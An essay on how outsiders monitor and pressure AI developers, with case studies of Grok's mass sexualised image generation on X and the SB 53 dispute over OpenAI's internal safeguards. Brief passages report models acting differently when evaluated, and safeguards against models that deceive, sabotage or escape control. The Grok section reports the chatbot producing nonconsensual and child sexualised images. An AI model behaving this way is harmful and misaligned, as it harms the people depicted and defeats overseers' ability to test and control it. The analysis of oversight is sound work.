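# The capacity of civil society and regulators to monitor and pressure AI developers

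## What it takes to watch and influence an AI developer

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, that train and release large general-purpose AI models. Their models answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on other people's computers, so a mistake or deliberate shortcut at one company can affect people who have never dealt with it.

Several kinds of outsiders have a stake in what AI developers do. The public includes everyone who uses the models or is affected by them. Consumer groups represent people as buyers, on matters such as privacy, price and defective products. Advocacy groups campaign for a cause, such as protecting children or preventing catastrophic accidents, and their supporters may include no customers. Both kinds of group belong to civil society, which is made up of organisations that are neither government nor business. Regulators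 are public authorities with legal powers over companies, such as a US state attorney general or the European Commission's AI Office.

Bommelaer de Leusse and Noro (2025), in *Civil Society*, call civil society a necessary "counterpower" because they doubt that governments can monitor and influence AI developers alone. Public institutions struggle to hire people with the necessary expertise, so they rely on consultants or on the AI companies themselves. Slow economic growth also makes it hard for politicians to refuse companies that promise efficiency in exchange for light regulation.

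Outsiders have two distinct jobs, monitoring AI developers and pressuring them. Monitoring means finding out what a developer has built and how the company behaves. Pressure means getting it to change something, whether through bad publicity, a lawsuit, a new law or a fine. An outsider may be able to do one but not the other. A researcher who documents a dangerous flaw may have no way to get it fixed, and a regulator that can impose enormous fines cannot penalize conduct it does not know about.

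### Hidden information and hidden action

Monitoring is difficult because the company knows facts about its systems or conduct that its overseers do not, a problem called information asymmetry. Economists distinguish hidden information (what a thing is like) from hidden action (what somebody did).

COMPAS, a commercial statistical tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, is an example of hidden information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had to rule on its use in sentencing without being able to verify its method, because the method was a trade secret (Rost, 2026, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*). The court allowed judges to keep using COMPAS but required written warnings about its limitations and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence. Anyone with statistical training could have understood and assessed the tool if given access.

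Hidden action could occur if a developer cut its safety testing short to keep up with a rival. The developer might promise a month of testing before every release in its safety framework, its published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. With a rival about to launch, managers might then give the testers only a week. Outsiders would see the model and its system card, the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, but they would not see how long the testers had. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel observes that such decisions increasingly happen behind closed doors within corporations.

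Access to the product solves only one of these problems. A court could have settled its doubts about COMPAS by examining it. But examining the imaginary model would not reveal the shortened tests, since a model tested for one week may behave exactly like one tested for four. To learn about the decision, an outsider needs internal records, an employee willing to talk, or someone who was on site at the time.

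Even the developer does not know some facts about its models. Rost notes that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and behave differently. Even full access to a model's internal parameters and training logs does not resolve this. This limits what transparency rules can achieve, because developers cannot disclose what nobody knows. Rost's comparison of six governance arrangements suggests that this kind of opacity grows as the systems become more capable than their overseers. With six cases and one person rating them, this is more a hypothesis than a finding, and Rost presents it as one.

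### Patrols and alarms

Political scientists faced the same problem when they asked how the US Congress could control federal agencies that knew far more than it did. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two methods. In police-patrol oversight, an authority inspects routinely, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, it acts after outsiders report a problem. McCubbins and Schwartz thought Congress was sensible to do little patrolling, which critics took for neglect. It had set up procedures through which aggrieved people could complain, and it left the work of watching to them.

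Alarms can also deter misconduct, because an official who expects somebody to complain may behave well in the first place. A lack of complaints can therefore mean either that the deterrent is working or that nobody noticed the misconduct.

Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, describe three ways an overseer can get information it lacks. It can investigate directly, which takes time and effort and gives up much of the efficiency that made delegation attractive. It can ask the agency it oversees, which has the facts but may not want to share them. Or it can ask a knowledgeable third party, who may have reasons to mislead. In AI, the counterparts are an inspection of the developer, the developer's system card, and a report from an outside researcher, a competitor or a former employee.

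Lupia and McCubbins point out that anyone who communicates has an opportunity to lie but not everyone has a motive, so an overseer who wants to learn from a report has to know something about the writer's incentives. If the overseer cannot tell good conduct from bad, its power to reward and punish is useless, because it does not know which to do. They conclude that in such a case delegating a decision amounts to giving it up.

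Alarm oversight works well when the injured party knows about the injury, as a farmer does when a subsidy fails to arrive. With many of the harms that people fear from AI, there is no injured party who knows to complain. A job applicant whom a model has unfairly marked down sees only a rejection letter. A chatbot that slightly tilts the views of millions of users leaves none of them with a grievance. And if a developer finds in internal tests that its model could help someone build a weapon, and releases the model anyway, there is no victim until someone builds the weapon.

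Complaints can also mislead the people who rely on them, and *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews several ways this can happen. It compares the clients of a public agency to students, who complain about unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. The analogy extends to chatbots, since users have good reason to complain when a model refuses a harmless request and good reason to keep quiet when it gives them dangerous help. A developer or regulator that relied only on complaints would therefore learn a lot about where the model is too cautious and almost nothing about where it is too permissive.

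A sentinel with extreme views creates a different problem, because it may sound the alarm so often over marginal matters that the overseer stops listening. Cameron and Gordon also find, in their model of elections, that accusations from a political challenger can inform voters very well, but only if voters can check them with almost no effort. Otherwise the accused politician can dismiss them as fake. An advocacy group that accuses a developer of breaking a promise is in much the same position. Screenshots and published documents that anyone can look up will help its case a great deal, but the developer can easily deny an anonymous account of what happened in a meeting.

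So alarms are probably adequate for visible harms with identifiable victims. For test results, security lapses and internal decisions, overseers need patrols or insiders.

### Why ten million people can lose to three firms

People who know about a harm may still not act on it. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested people will not act to achieve a shared goal, even if they all agree on it, unless their group is small or something forces or rewards individual participation.

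Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 to each of 10 million people, or $100 million in all, while blocking it would be worth $20 million to each of three firms, or $60 million in all. On a simple count, the rule should pass, because the public would gain $40 million more than the firms would lose.

Now suppose that a campaign for the rule costs $5 million, or 50 cents a head, and that every dollar raised adds equally to its chance of success. One person's 50 cents raises that chance by one in ten million. That increase is worth $10 to the public as a whole, 20 times the contribution, but only one ten-thousandth of a cent to the person who paid. That person will also benefit if the rule passes without their help, which economists call the free-rider problem. People who weigh only their own costs and benefits will therefore keep their 50 cents, and the campaign will never start.

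By contrast, any one of the three firms could pay the full cost of a successful $5 million campaign against the rule and still come out $15 million ahead.

Olson called a group like these three firms "privileged" and a group like the 10 million people "latent". He thought the contrast explained why business had so many lobbies. Of the 1,247 organisations in an index of US lobbying from the late 1940s, 825 represented business. Many trade associations were tiny. In metal products, 153 out of 421 had fewer than 20 members. Olson thought a particular industry tends to have outsized power over questions that matter specially to it, but that business does not always win, because on broad national questions the business community as a whole is a large and poorly organised group.

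Olson's claim, as Econlib puts it, was that organisers must find some way to give people an incentive to join. Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally, that thesis would be false, because consumer and advocacy groups exist. The American Medical Association gave doctors an incentive to join by offering journals and help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. A consumer magazine that pays for campaigns out of its subscriptions works in the same way.

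Olson admitted that his theory was not much use for studying philanthropic groups, which limits how well it applies to AI. A group backed by a foundation or a few rich donors does not need 50 cents from everyone, so it avoids the free-rider problem. But it depends on its donors, and critics can ask whom it represents. In a footnote, Olson also allowed that members of a mass movement might rationally contribute if they expected an infinite benefit, because even a tiny share of it would be worth the contribution. People who believe that AI could kill everyone are making a similar calculation about an infinite loss. This may partly explain why some of the most committed AI campaigners worry about extinction rather than, say, subscription terms.

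### Regulatory capture

If consumers cannot organise, a regulator might act for them. The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, published in 1971, gave a bleak account of how this usually turns out: "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's benefit. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, meaning that a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry at the expense of the public. (Stigler's article never used the phrase, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out.)

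The argument builds on Olson's, as ProMarket (2021) explains, that small groups of producers solve their collective action problem while consumers do not. Stigler added that if one group of voters wants a policy that slightly injures everyone else ("non-X"), "it will not pay non-X to discover this and act against the policy". An industry can also offer politicians the votes and money they need. It may want a subsidy in return, but Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors. This complicates the politics of AI safety rules, because an expensive testing requirement could be a sincere precaution and also protect established developers from newcomers who cannot afford it.

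Stigler's evidence was suggestive but not conclusive. One of his tests examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. Limits were looser where farms had more trucks and where the average rail haul was longer, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads. Together with road quality, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Interest groups evidently mattered, but a regulator who cared only about the public would also have considered road quality. Stigler himself described the results of his second test, on occupational licensing, as not robust.

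Later writers have objected most to Stigler's words "as a rule". One essay in ProMarket calls them an overclaim. A reply to Stigler, also in ProMarket, goes further and denies that industries generally acquire their regulation. It argues that regulators' beliefs about whether a rule will do good nearly always matter a great deal, so the thing to investigate is what information reaches regulators and what they find credible.

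Companies can capture a regulator without bribes, campaign donations or job offers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) lists policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data among the weaknesses that sophisticated interest groups can exploit. Von Knebel applies the idea to AI and calls it "information capture". A company can overwhelm a regulator with complex material or share only a favourable selection, and a regulator with no other source of facts will then reach the company's conclusions in good faith. AI is especially exposed because nearly all the relevant experts work for the companies being regulated, which pay far better than governments do. As a warning, von Knebel cites Boeing, which lobbied to certify its own aircraft, an arrangement that contributed to the 737 MAX disasters.

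Cutting off contact with the industry would be a poor answer, because the regulator would then know even less. Reiss (2012) argues that a close relationship can serve the public, for example when a company warns that a draft rule would have harmful side effects. Reiss treats when closeness helps and when it hurts as an empirical question. Von Knebel reports mixed evidence. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward toughness. Others find that commissioners who later took industry jobs became friendlier to industry in their last year in office.

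### Public-interest groups as a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite (1991) started from this dilemma in *Tripartism*, treating regulation as a repeated game between an agency and a firm. The firm can comply in good faith or evade, and the agency can be flexible or enforce every rule to the letter. Both do better if the firm complies and the agency is flexible, but each may be tempted to take advantage of the other. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, the threat of retaliation can keep them both cooperative.

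Long relationships and wide discretion also allow capture to develop. The standard precautions, such as rotating staff or limiting officials' discretion, make capture harder but also destroy cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite even found that some capture is desirable, because an agency that gives a little weight to the firm's interests is less tempted to crack down on a firm that is behaving well. As that weight grows, though, the agency also loses its incentive to retaliate against a firm that cheats.

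Their remedy, which they called tripartism, was to make public-interest groups a third party to regulation. Such a group would see the same information as the regulator, take part in its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to take the firm to court. The regulator could still be flexible, but the group would see when it was. This would address the earlier problems, because the group could raise the alarm based on inside information and take legal action even if the regulator did not.

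Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that watchdog groups might themselves be captured, since a firm that can capture a regulator can presumably capture a charity too. Their answer was contestability, meaning that other groups must be able to step in, so that a group that becomes too lenient risks losing its place. They illustrated this with the Australian Federation of Consumer Organisations, where one of them had worked. In the early 1980s the federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote product standards. For some of the others, it declined a seat "for the time being" and asked for the drafts and minutes, so the committee knew it might still join. Somebody must also choose which groups get the privileged seat. The proposals they discussed included having political parties name their choices in their election platforms and giving every citizen a publicly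 funded voucher to assign to a group.

Ayres and Braithwaite described their case as purely theoretical and asked others to find out where it holds. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of their wider programme, argues that they underrate how subtle and varied interest groups' influence is, and doubts that their recommendations would make regulation serve the general welfare any better. There are partial precedents, however. The Scholars Strategy Network points to the US Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which set flexible standards for whether banks were meeting local credit needs and had an agency publish data on their lending, which community groups could use to carry out "citizen audits" of the banks. According to von Knebel, Canada's energy regulator pays non-industry groups to prepare evidence and take part in hearings. This deals directly with Olson's problem, because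 the right to take part is not much use to a group that cannot afford to send anyone.

### When a penalty deters

Suppose now that outsiders have found a breach and somebody with power is willing to act. Whether this changes what developers do next time depends on a condition from the economics of crime, usually credited to the economist Gary Becker. For a company that weighs costs against benefits, a penalty deters a breach only if

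*probability of detection × probability of sanction once detected × penalty > gain from the breach.*

Suppose a developer would gain $40 million by skipping a required safety test and releasing its model early, and the penalty is $100 million. If the chance of detection is 20%, and the chance that detection leads to a sanction is 50%, the expected penalty is only $10 million, so the developer can expect to come out $30 million ahead by breaking the rule.

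| Chance of detection | Chance of sanction once detected | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does it deter a $40 million breach? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 50% | $100 million | $10 million | No |
| 40% | 50% | $100 million | $20 million | No |
| 40% | 100% | $100 million | $40 million | No, it only breaks even |
| 40% | 100% | $200 million | $80 million | Yes |

Because the terms are multiplied, a very low value for one can cancel out high values for the others. A $10 billion fine deters nothing if there is no chance of detection. Better monitoring raises the probability of detection. The probability of sanction depends on whether the regulator has the staff, legal authority and independence to see a case through, and regulatory capture lowers it. Legislators usually set the maximum fine, but the penalty in the formula also includes lost customers, departing employees and months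 of delay, so a campaign group with no legal powers can still contribute to deterrence. An authority can also remove the gain, on the other side of the inequality, by ordering the company to withdraw the model.

The condition applies only to deliberate breaches, so it does not cover a company that does not realise its model is dangerous. It also fails for the largest harms, since no company can pay a fine greater than everything it owns. A developer that believes it is racing for a decisive lead may value the gain so highly that no realistic fine would match it. In these cases outsiders would have to prevent the conduct, because punishing it afterwards would be too late.

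Political theorists have a similar checklist for accountability in general. Rost uses Mark Bovens's version, which requires that overseers can observe conduct and make the responsible party justify it before a competent body that can impose consequences. Bovens's list leaves out who pays for this work, which is central to Olson's argument. Adding it gives three questions to ask about any attempt to oversee an AI developer. What could outsiders see? What money, expertise and legal standing did they have? And what could they make the company do?

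## Measuring sexualised images produced by Grok

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X discovered that they could undress strangers in photos by asking Grok, an AI chatbot. They replied to somebody's photo with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok publicly posted the altered picture underneath. Some of the pictures were of children. Elon Musk owns both X and Grok's developer, xAI.

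### The warning in August 2025

xAI had launched an image and video generator, Grok Imagine, on 4 August 2025. One setting, "Spicy", turned generated pictures into videos that could include nudity. A journalist at The Verge tried it and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. On 14 August the Consumer Federation of America and 14 other groups sent US authorities an *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025). Testing on 11 August had shown that the tool did not offer the Spicy setting for real photos that users uploaded. The groups warned that xAI could lift this limit at any moment, and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes".

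The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA renews urgent call for enforcement against xAI* reports that the complaint went to 145 offices: the attorneys general of all 50 states and the District of Columbia, 93 US Attorneys' Offices and the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint asked them to enforce existing laws, citing statutes in 38 states against AI-generated intimate images made without consent, as well as consumer protection and children's privacy law.

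None of the authorities seems to have acted publicly before the images spread. On 5 January 2026, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026) was still urging them to open investigations, and noted that regulators in India, Canada, the UK and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act. One of the authorities may have started a confidential inquiry, but if so, it did not stop xAI from letting Grok edit real people's photos on X. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January, five months after the complaint.

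The groups had predicted the harm accurately, and they read existing law as already covering it. But most of the eventual victims had not yet been harmed, and alarm oversight, which relies on victims to complain, works poorly at that stage.

### How outsiders counted the images

The European non-profit AI Forensics published the first large study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. It covered 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, collected without filtering by content. One of Google's Gemini models classified each image by whether it showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, whether they wore minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and whether they were a public figure. People in minimal clothing appeared in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people were women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions, but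 a sample that small can easily miss the true share by ten percentage points, so the check would have revealed large classifier errors but not a modest bias.

Gemini classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or under, but most of these were not sexualised. Bouchaud checked them by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. In many of the other cases, teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina, and other users had then asked for something degrading or sexual, which Grok produced.

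Classifiers cannot detect whether the person in an image consented, so Bouchaud looked for indirect evidence in a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. About 95% were replies, and in nearly all of those the person mentioning Grok had not written the original post. This suggests that people were mostly altering other people's photos, though only about a quarter of the posts were clearly requests for images.

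Bouchaud made no claim about X as a whole. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, did. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images from those Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January, as The New York Times (2026) reported. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 of children. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, CCDH then scaled these counts up to a total of about 4.6 million images, so that each image in the sample stood for about 231 on X:

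*12,995 × 231 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images*

*101 × 231 ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children*

Sampling error alone would rarely move the first estimate by more than about 30,000 in either direction. The second estimate rests on only 101 images, and the same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range accounts for images that the classifier got wrong, or for an error in the 4.6 million total, which would change both estimates by the same proportion. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, which treats a central estimate as a minimum and a researcher's category as a legal one.

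The New York Times made its own count, which is the best reason to trust the order of magnitude. It ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual, and reviewers checked a selection by hand. It estimated that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. CCDH's figure for women was almost two million in 11 days, according to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. The two figures are close even though the counts used different samples.

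Rougher counts varied far more. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that Copyleaks, an AI detection company, found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute on 31 December. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour, 190 times the Copyleaks rate. Copyleaks called its figure conservative. It covered only the images the company happened to observe, which were an unknown fraction of Grok's output, so nobody could estimate the total from it.

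### What officials did, and what X changed

Most of the dates below come from a timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Ofcom is the UK's communications regulator.

| January 2026 | Outside groups and press | Authorities | X and xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | | France begins investigating the deepfakes | |
| 5 | AI Forensics publishes its first study | Ofcom contacts X and demands an explanation by 9 January | |
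| 7 | Bloomberg reports Oh's count | | |
| 8 | | The European Commission orders X to keep its internal documents on Grok | |
| 9 | | Ofcom's deadline arrives | X limits Grok's image tool to paying users |
| 12 | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation. Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok | |
| 14–15 | | California opens an investigation | X restricts edits that undress real people |
| 22 | CCDH and The New York Times publish their estimates | | |
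| 26 | | The Commission opens a formal investigation | |

X's first change did little to protect anyone. Paying users had made 22% of the images before it and made virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics said that X had monetised the restriction rather than removing the capability. The second change went further. When AI Forensics sampled Grok's images again on 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% showed people in minimal clothing, down from about half. But Grok's own website and app, which are separate from X, still produced far more explicit material. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters found Grok still generated sexualised images after the restrictions, even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

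The investigations have moved much more slowly than X did. Ofcom's is the best documented. The week after opening it, the regulator sent X legally binding information requests, and in February and March its staff used test accounts to study Grok on X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that the regulator found some accounts could still reach pornography without having proved their age. X fixed this at once, and in October Ofcom set that part of the case aside without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. It had not yet issued even a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before any fine. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can also ask a court to have the site blocked.

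The European Commission's case against X was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle called it a critical test of the Digital Services Act. This EU law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. X could be fined up to 6% of its global turnover. The Commission had already fined it €120 million in December 2025 over account verification and advertising (Euronews, 2026). The investigation is also examining whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. Vergnolle found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and that in one of them it had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

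The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened a separate inquiry into X and xAI on 3 February. It is unclear where that inquiry and California's now stand. Since 6 February, it has been a crime in the UK to create such an image or ask for one. Previously, if the subject was an adult, only sharing the image or threatening to share it was illegal. An EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December.

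### Why this was easy to monitor

Outsiders could sample Grok's outputs because it answered in public, whereas most chatbots reply to one person in a private window. AI Forensics could therefore gather its data on 2 January and publish three days later, using a cheap commercial model for most of the classification. It could then repeat the measurement to check for itself whether X's fix had worked.

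The images were also easy to interpret. Anyone can recognise a woman in a bikini and understand why she might object to a stranger altering her photo to show her in one. Judging whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon takes specialists, who may disagree. Age was the hardest thing to judge from the images, which is why the estimates for children are the weakest.

Officials could open cases within days because the UK already prohibited sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and both British and EU law required platforms to deal with illegal content. But these laws only partly cover chatbots. Ofcom explained in a February 2026 update that it could investigate X for the spread of the images but not the standalone Grok service for creating illegal ones, because the Online Safety Act mostly covers content that users share with each other or find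 through a search. AI Forensics describes a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, which applies to X but not to Grok's own website and apps. The standalone service, which regulators could do least about, produced the most explicit images and was also harder for outsiders to monitor.

Platforms can restrict researchers' access even to public posts. In *Sexualized images on X*, Marsh, who leads technology research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says X blocked the group's research into nonconsensual sexual images.

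### Did the studies make X change course?

X restricted Grok within about two weeks of the surge. The two most thorough counts, by CCDH and The New York Times, were published a week after X's second change, so they cannot have prompted the restrictions. Only AI Forensics' study and the rougher counts came early enough to have contributed, and they did not start the official response. French authorities were investigating three days before AI Forensics published, and Ofcom contacted X on the day of publication. By 6 January, *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) was already reporting a backlash from governments around the world.

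Press outrage and government threats may instead have led X to restrict Grok, and this explanation fits the dates better. X introduced its paywall on the day of Ofcom's deadline. The stronger restrictions came two or three days after Ofcom opened its case and two countries blocked Grok. The timing is still weak evidence, because so much happened in the same fortnight that almost any cause would have a plausible event just before X's decision. Apple and Google could also have threatened to remove the apps from their stores. AI Forensics' timeline lists no such threat, so it cannot confirm or rule out that explanation.

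Some of the decline may have had nothing to do with pressure. Firstpost reports that Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm, saw requests peak on 2 January, a week before X changed anything. If users were getting bored, the number of images would have fallen anyway. Peryton's peak of nearly 200,000 requests a day is less than half of CCDH's average of about 420,000 images a day. The two organisations were evidently counting different things, so Peryton's figure is better evidence about timing than about scale. Boredom is a less natural explanation for the fall in the share of images showing minimal clothing, from half to under a tenth, although the paywall may have contributed by changing who used the tool.

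The most likely explanation is that journalists and victims raised the alarm, governments threatened X, and the early studies made it harder for X to dismiss the problem as a few bad users. How much each contributed depends on what X's managers were thinking between 5 and 14 January, which a sample of images cannot show.

### What a count of images cannot reach

Outside researchers cannot examine Grok's training data for the same reason. Vergnolle notes accusations that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material. Grok's outputs cannot show whether this is true, because an image model can combine what it learned from ordinary photos of children with what it learned from adult pornography. Someone would have to inspect the data, but the Consumer Federation of America complained in August 2025 that xAI did not disclose it. The Information Commissioner's Office may learn more, since its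 inquiry covers how xAI developed Grok as well as how X used it.

Sampling also cannot show whether anyone inside xAI gave a warning, or who overruled them. What little outsiders know about the company's internal safeguards comes from leaks and litigation. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Vergnolle also cites a March 2026 Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. Proving that allegation about his intent would require messages or witnesses.

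Regulators can demand such evidence, but the public might not see it. When somebody used the UK's freedom of information law to request X's response to Ofcom's enquiries, Ofcom refused, citing an exemption that applies regardless of the public interest. Under the tripartism that Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, a group such as AI Forensics would see the same information as the regulator. It can now count what Grok posts but has no right to read X's response to Ofcom. The Commission's order that X preserve its internal documents on Grok expires at the end of 2026.

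## The Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a small American watchdog, tried to check whether OpenAI had kept a promise about how it would control a powerful model inside its own offices. This was far less visible than Grok's behavior, which outsiders could check because X published the images. The group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, a California law that had taken effect only weeks earlier. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the case might become the law's first test.

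### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025, a year after California's governor vetoed a stronger bill. The law requires each large developer to write a safety framework and follow it, but sets no safety standards itself. A California Assembly committee analysis called this approach "very light-touch". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes it as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

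AGORA's database of AI laws includes the full text of California's SB 53 (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue (including affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

| Duty | Who must do it | Who sees the result |
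| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | The public |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | All frontier developers, though only large ones must include risk assessments | The public |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months | Large developers | California's Office of Emergency Services |
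| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | All frontier developers | The Office of Emergency Services |

In the framework, the developer must explain how it decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous and what it will do in that case. "Catastrophic" means contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Developers must publish any material change to their frameworks, with a justification, within 30 days. A system card can serve as the transparency report.

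The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services only has to review developers' reports. All of these reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary.

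The law also bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, and from using contracts to stop them from reporting one. This protection covers only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Late amendments narrowed the group, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), although other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with the relevant authority inside the company, so this provision would not protect an engineer who took the same information to the Midas Project.

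A large developer that violates the law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The Midas Project can therefore accuse OpenAI in public but cannot take it to court, a right Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public-interest groups to have. The cap is also low. If a developer stood to gain $40 million from skipping a test, as in the earlier example, fines alone would deter it only if it were certain to pay the maximum for more than 40 violations.

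### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity. A High model can remove bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but the results were too good to rule it out. GPT-5.3-Codex passed the company's thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity benchmarks. On one, it succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated attacks, compared with eight for the previous Codex model.

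A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three main requirements for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI must keep the model secure, have safeguards against misuse before releasing it to outsiders, and have safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use by its own staff. Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model that acts against its developer's wishes, perhaps by deceiving people, sabotaging research or escaping its controls.

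The Midas Project argued that the High rating had triggered the requirement for misalignment safeguards, that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place, and that SB 53 made this broken promise a violation of the law.

The best evidence for the middle step comes from OpenAI. The company had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only asynchronously, which means it reviewed what a model had done and could not stop it first. OpenAI acknowledged that this did not protect against harm adequately for a Safeguards Report on internal use. Under the framework, a Safeguards Report sets out the company's safeguards and the evidence that they work.

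Nolan writes that the missing safeguards were due "before deployment", which could be taken to mean before the public release, but the framework ties them to internal use. Releasing the model to customers required safeguards against misuse, which the system card describes at length. If OpenAI did break its promise, it did so by using the model internally without the required safeguards, perhaps before the public had heard of the model.

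### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had addressed the issue in the system card before the Midas Project complained. The company wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a High model. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, and that it would make this clearer in future versions.

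Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The company based this conclusion on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, the committee of OpenAI leaders that reviews such decisions.

The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove this, because an earlier, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that had supported SB 53, read the documents and wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

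### Which reading fits the text better?

The phrase "in conjunction with" was already in OpenAI's 2025 framework before the company used it in February. It appears in the same table entry, but in the column that describes risks rather than the one that lists safeguards. OpenAI wrote there that a High model that also had long-range autonomy might get around the company's technical controls and so undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

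This gives OpenAI a reasonable argument based on the purpose of the safeguards. The entry describes only two risks. One depends on the model's autonomy, and the other is that people will use the model to carry out more cyberattacks. Misalignment safeguards would do little about the second risk, so they must be meant for the first, which a model without autonomy does not pose. The safeguards column is also headed "risk-specific", which suggests that each safeguard addresses a particular risk.

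The wording of the requirement favours the Midas Project, because its only condition is large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could have added a condition about autonomy if it had wanted one.

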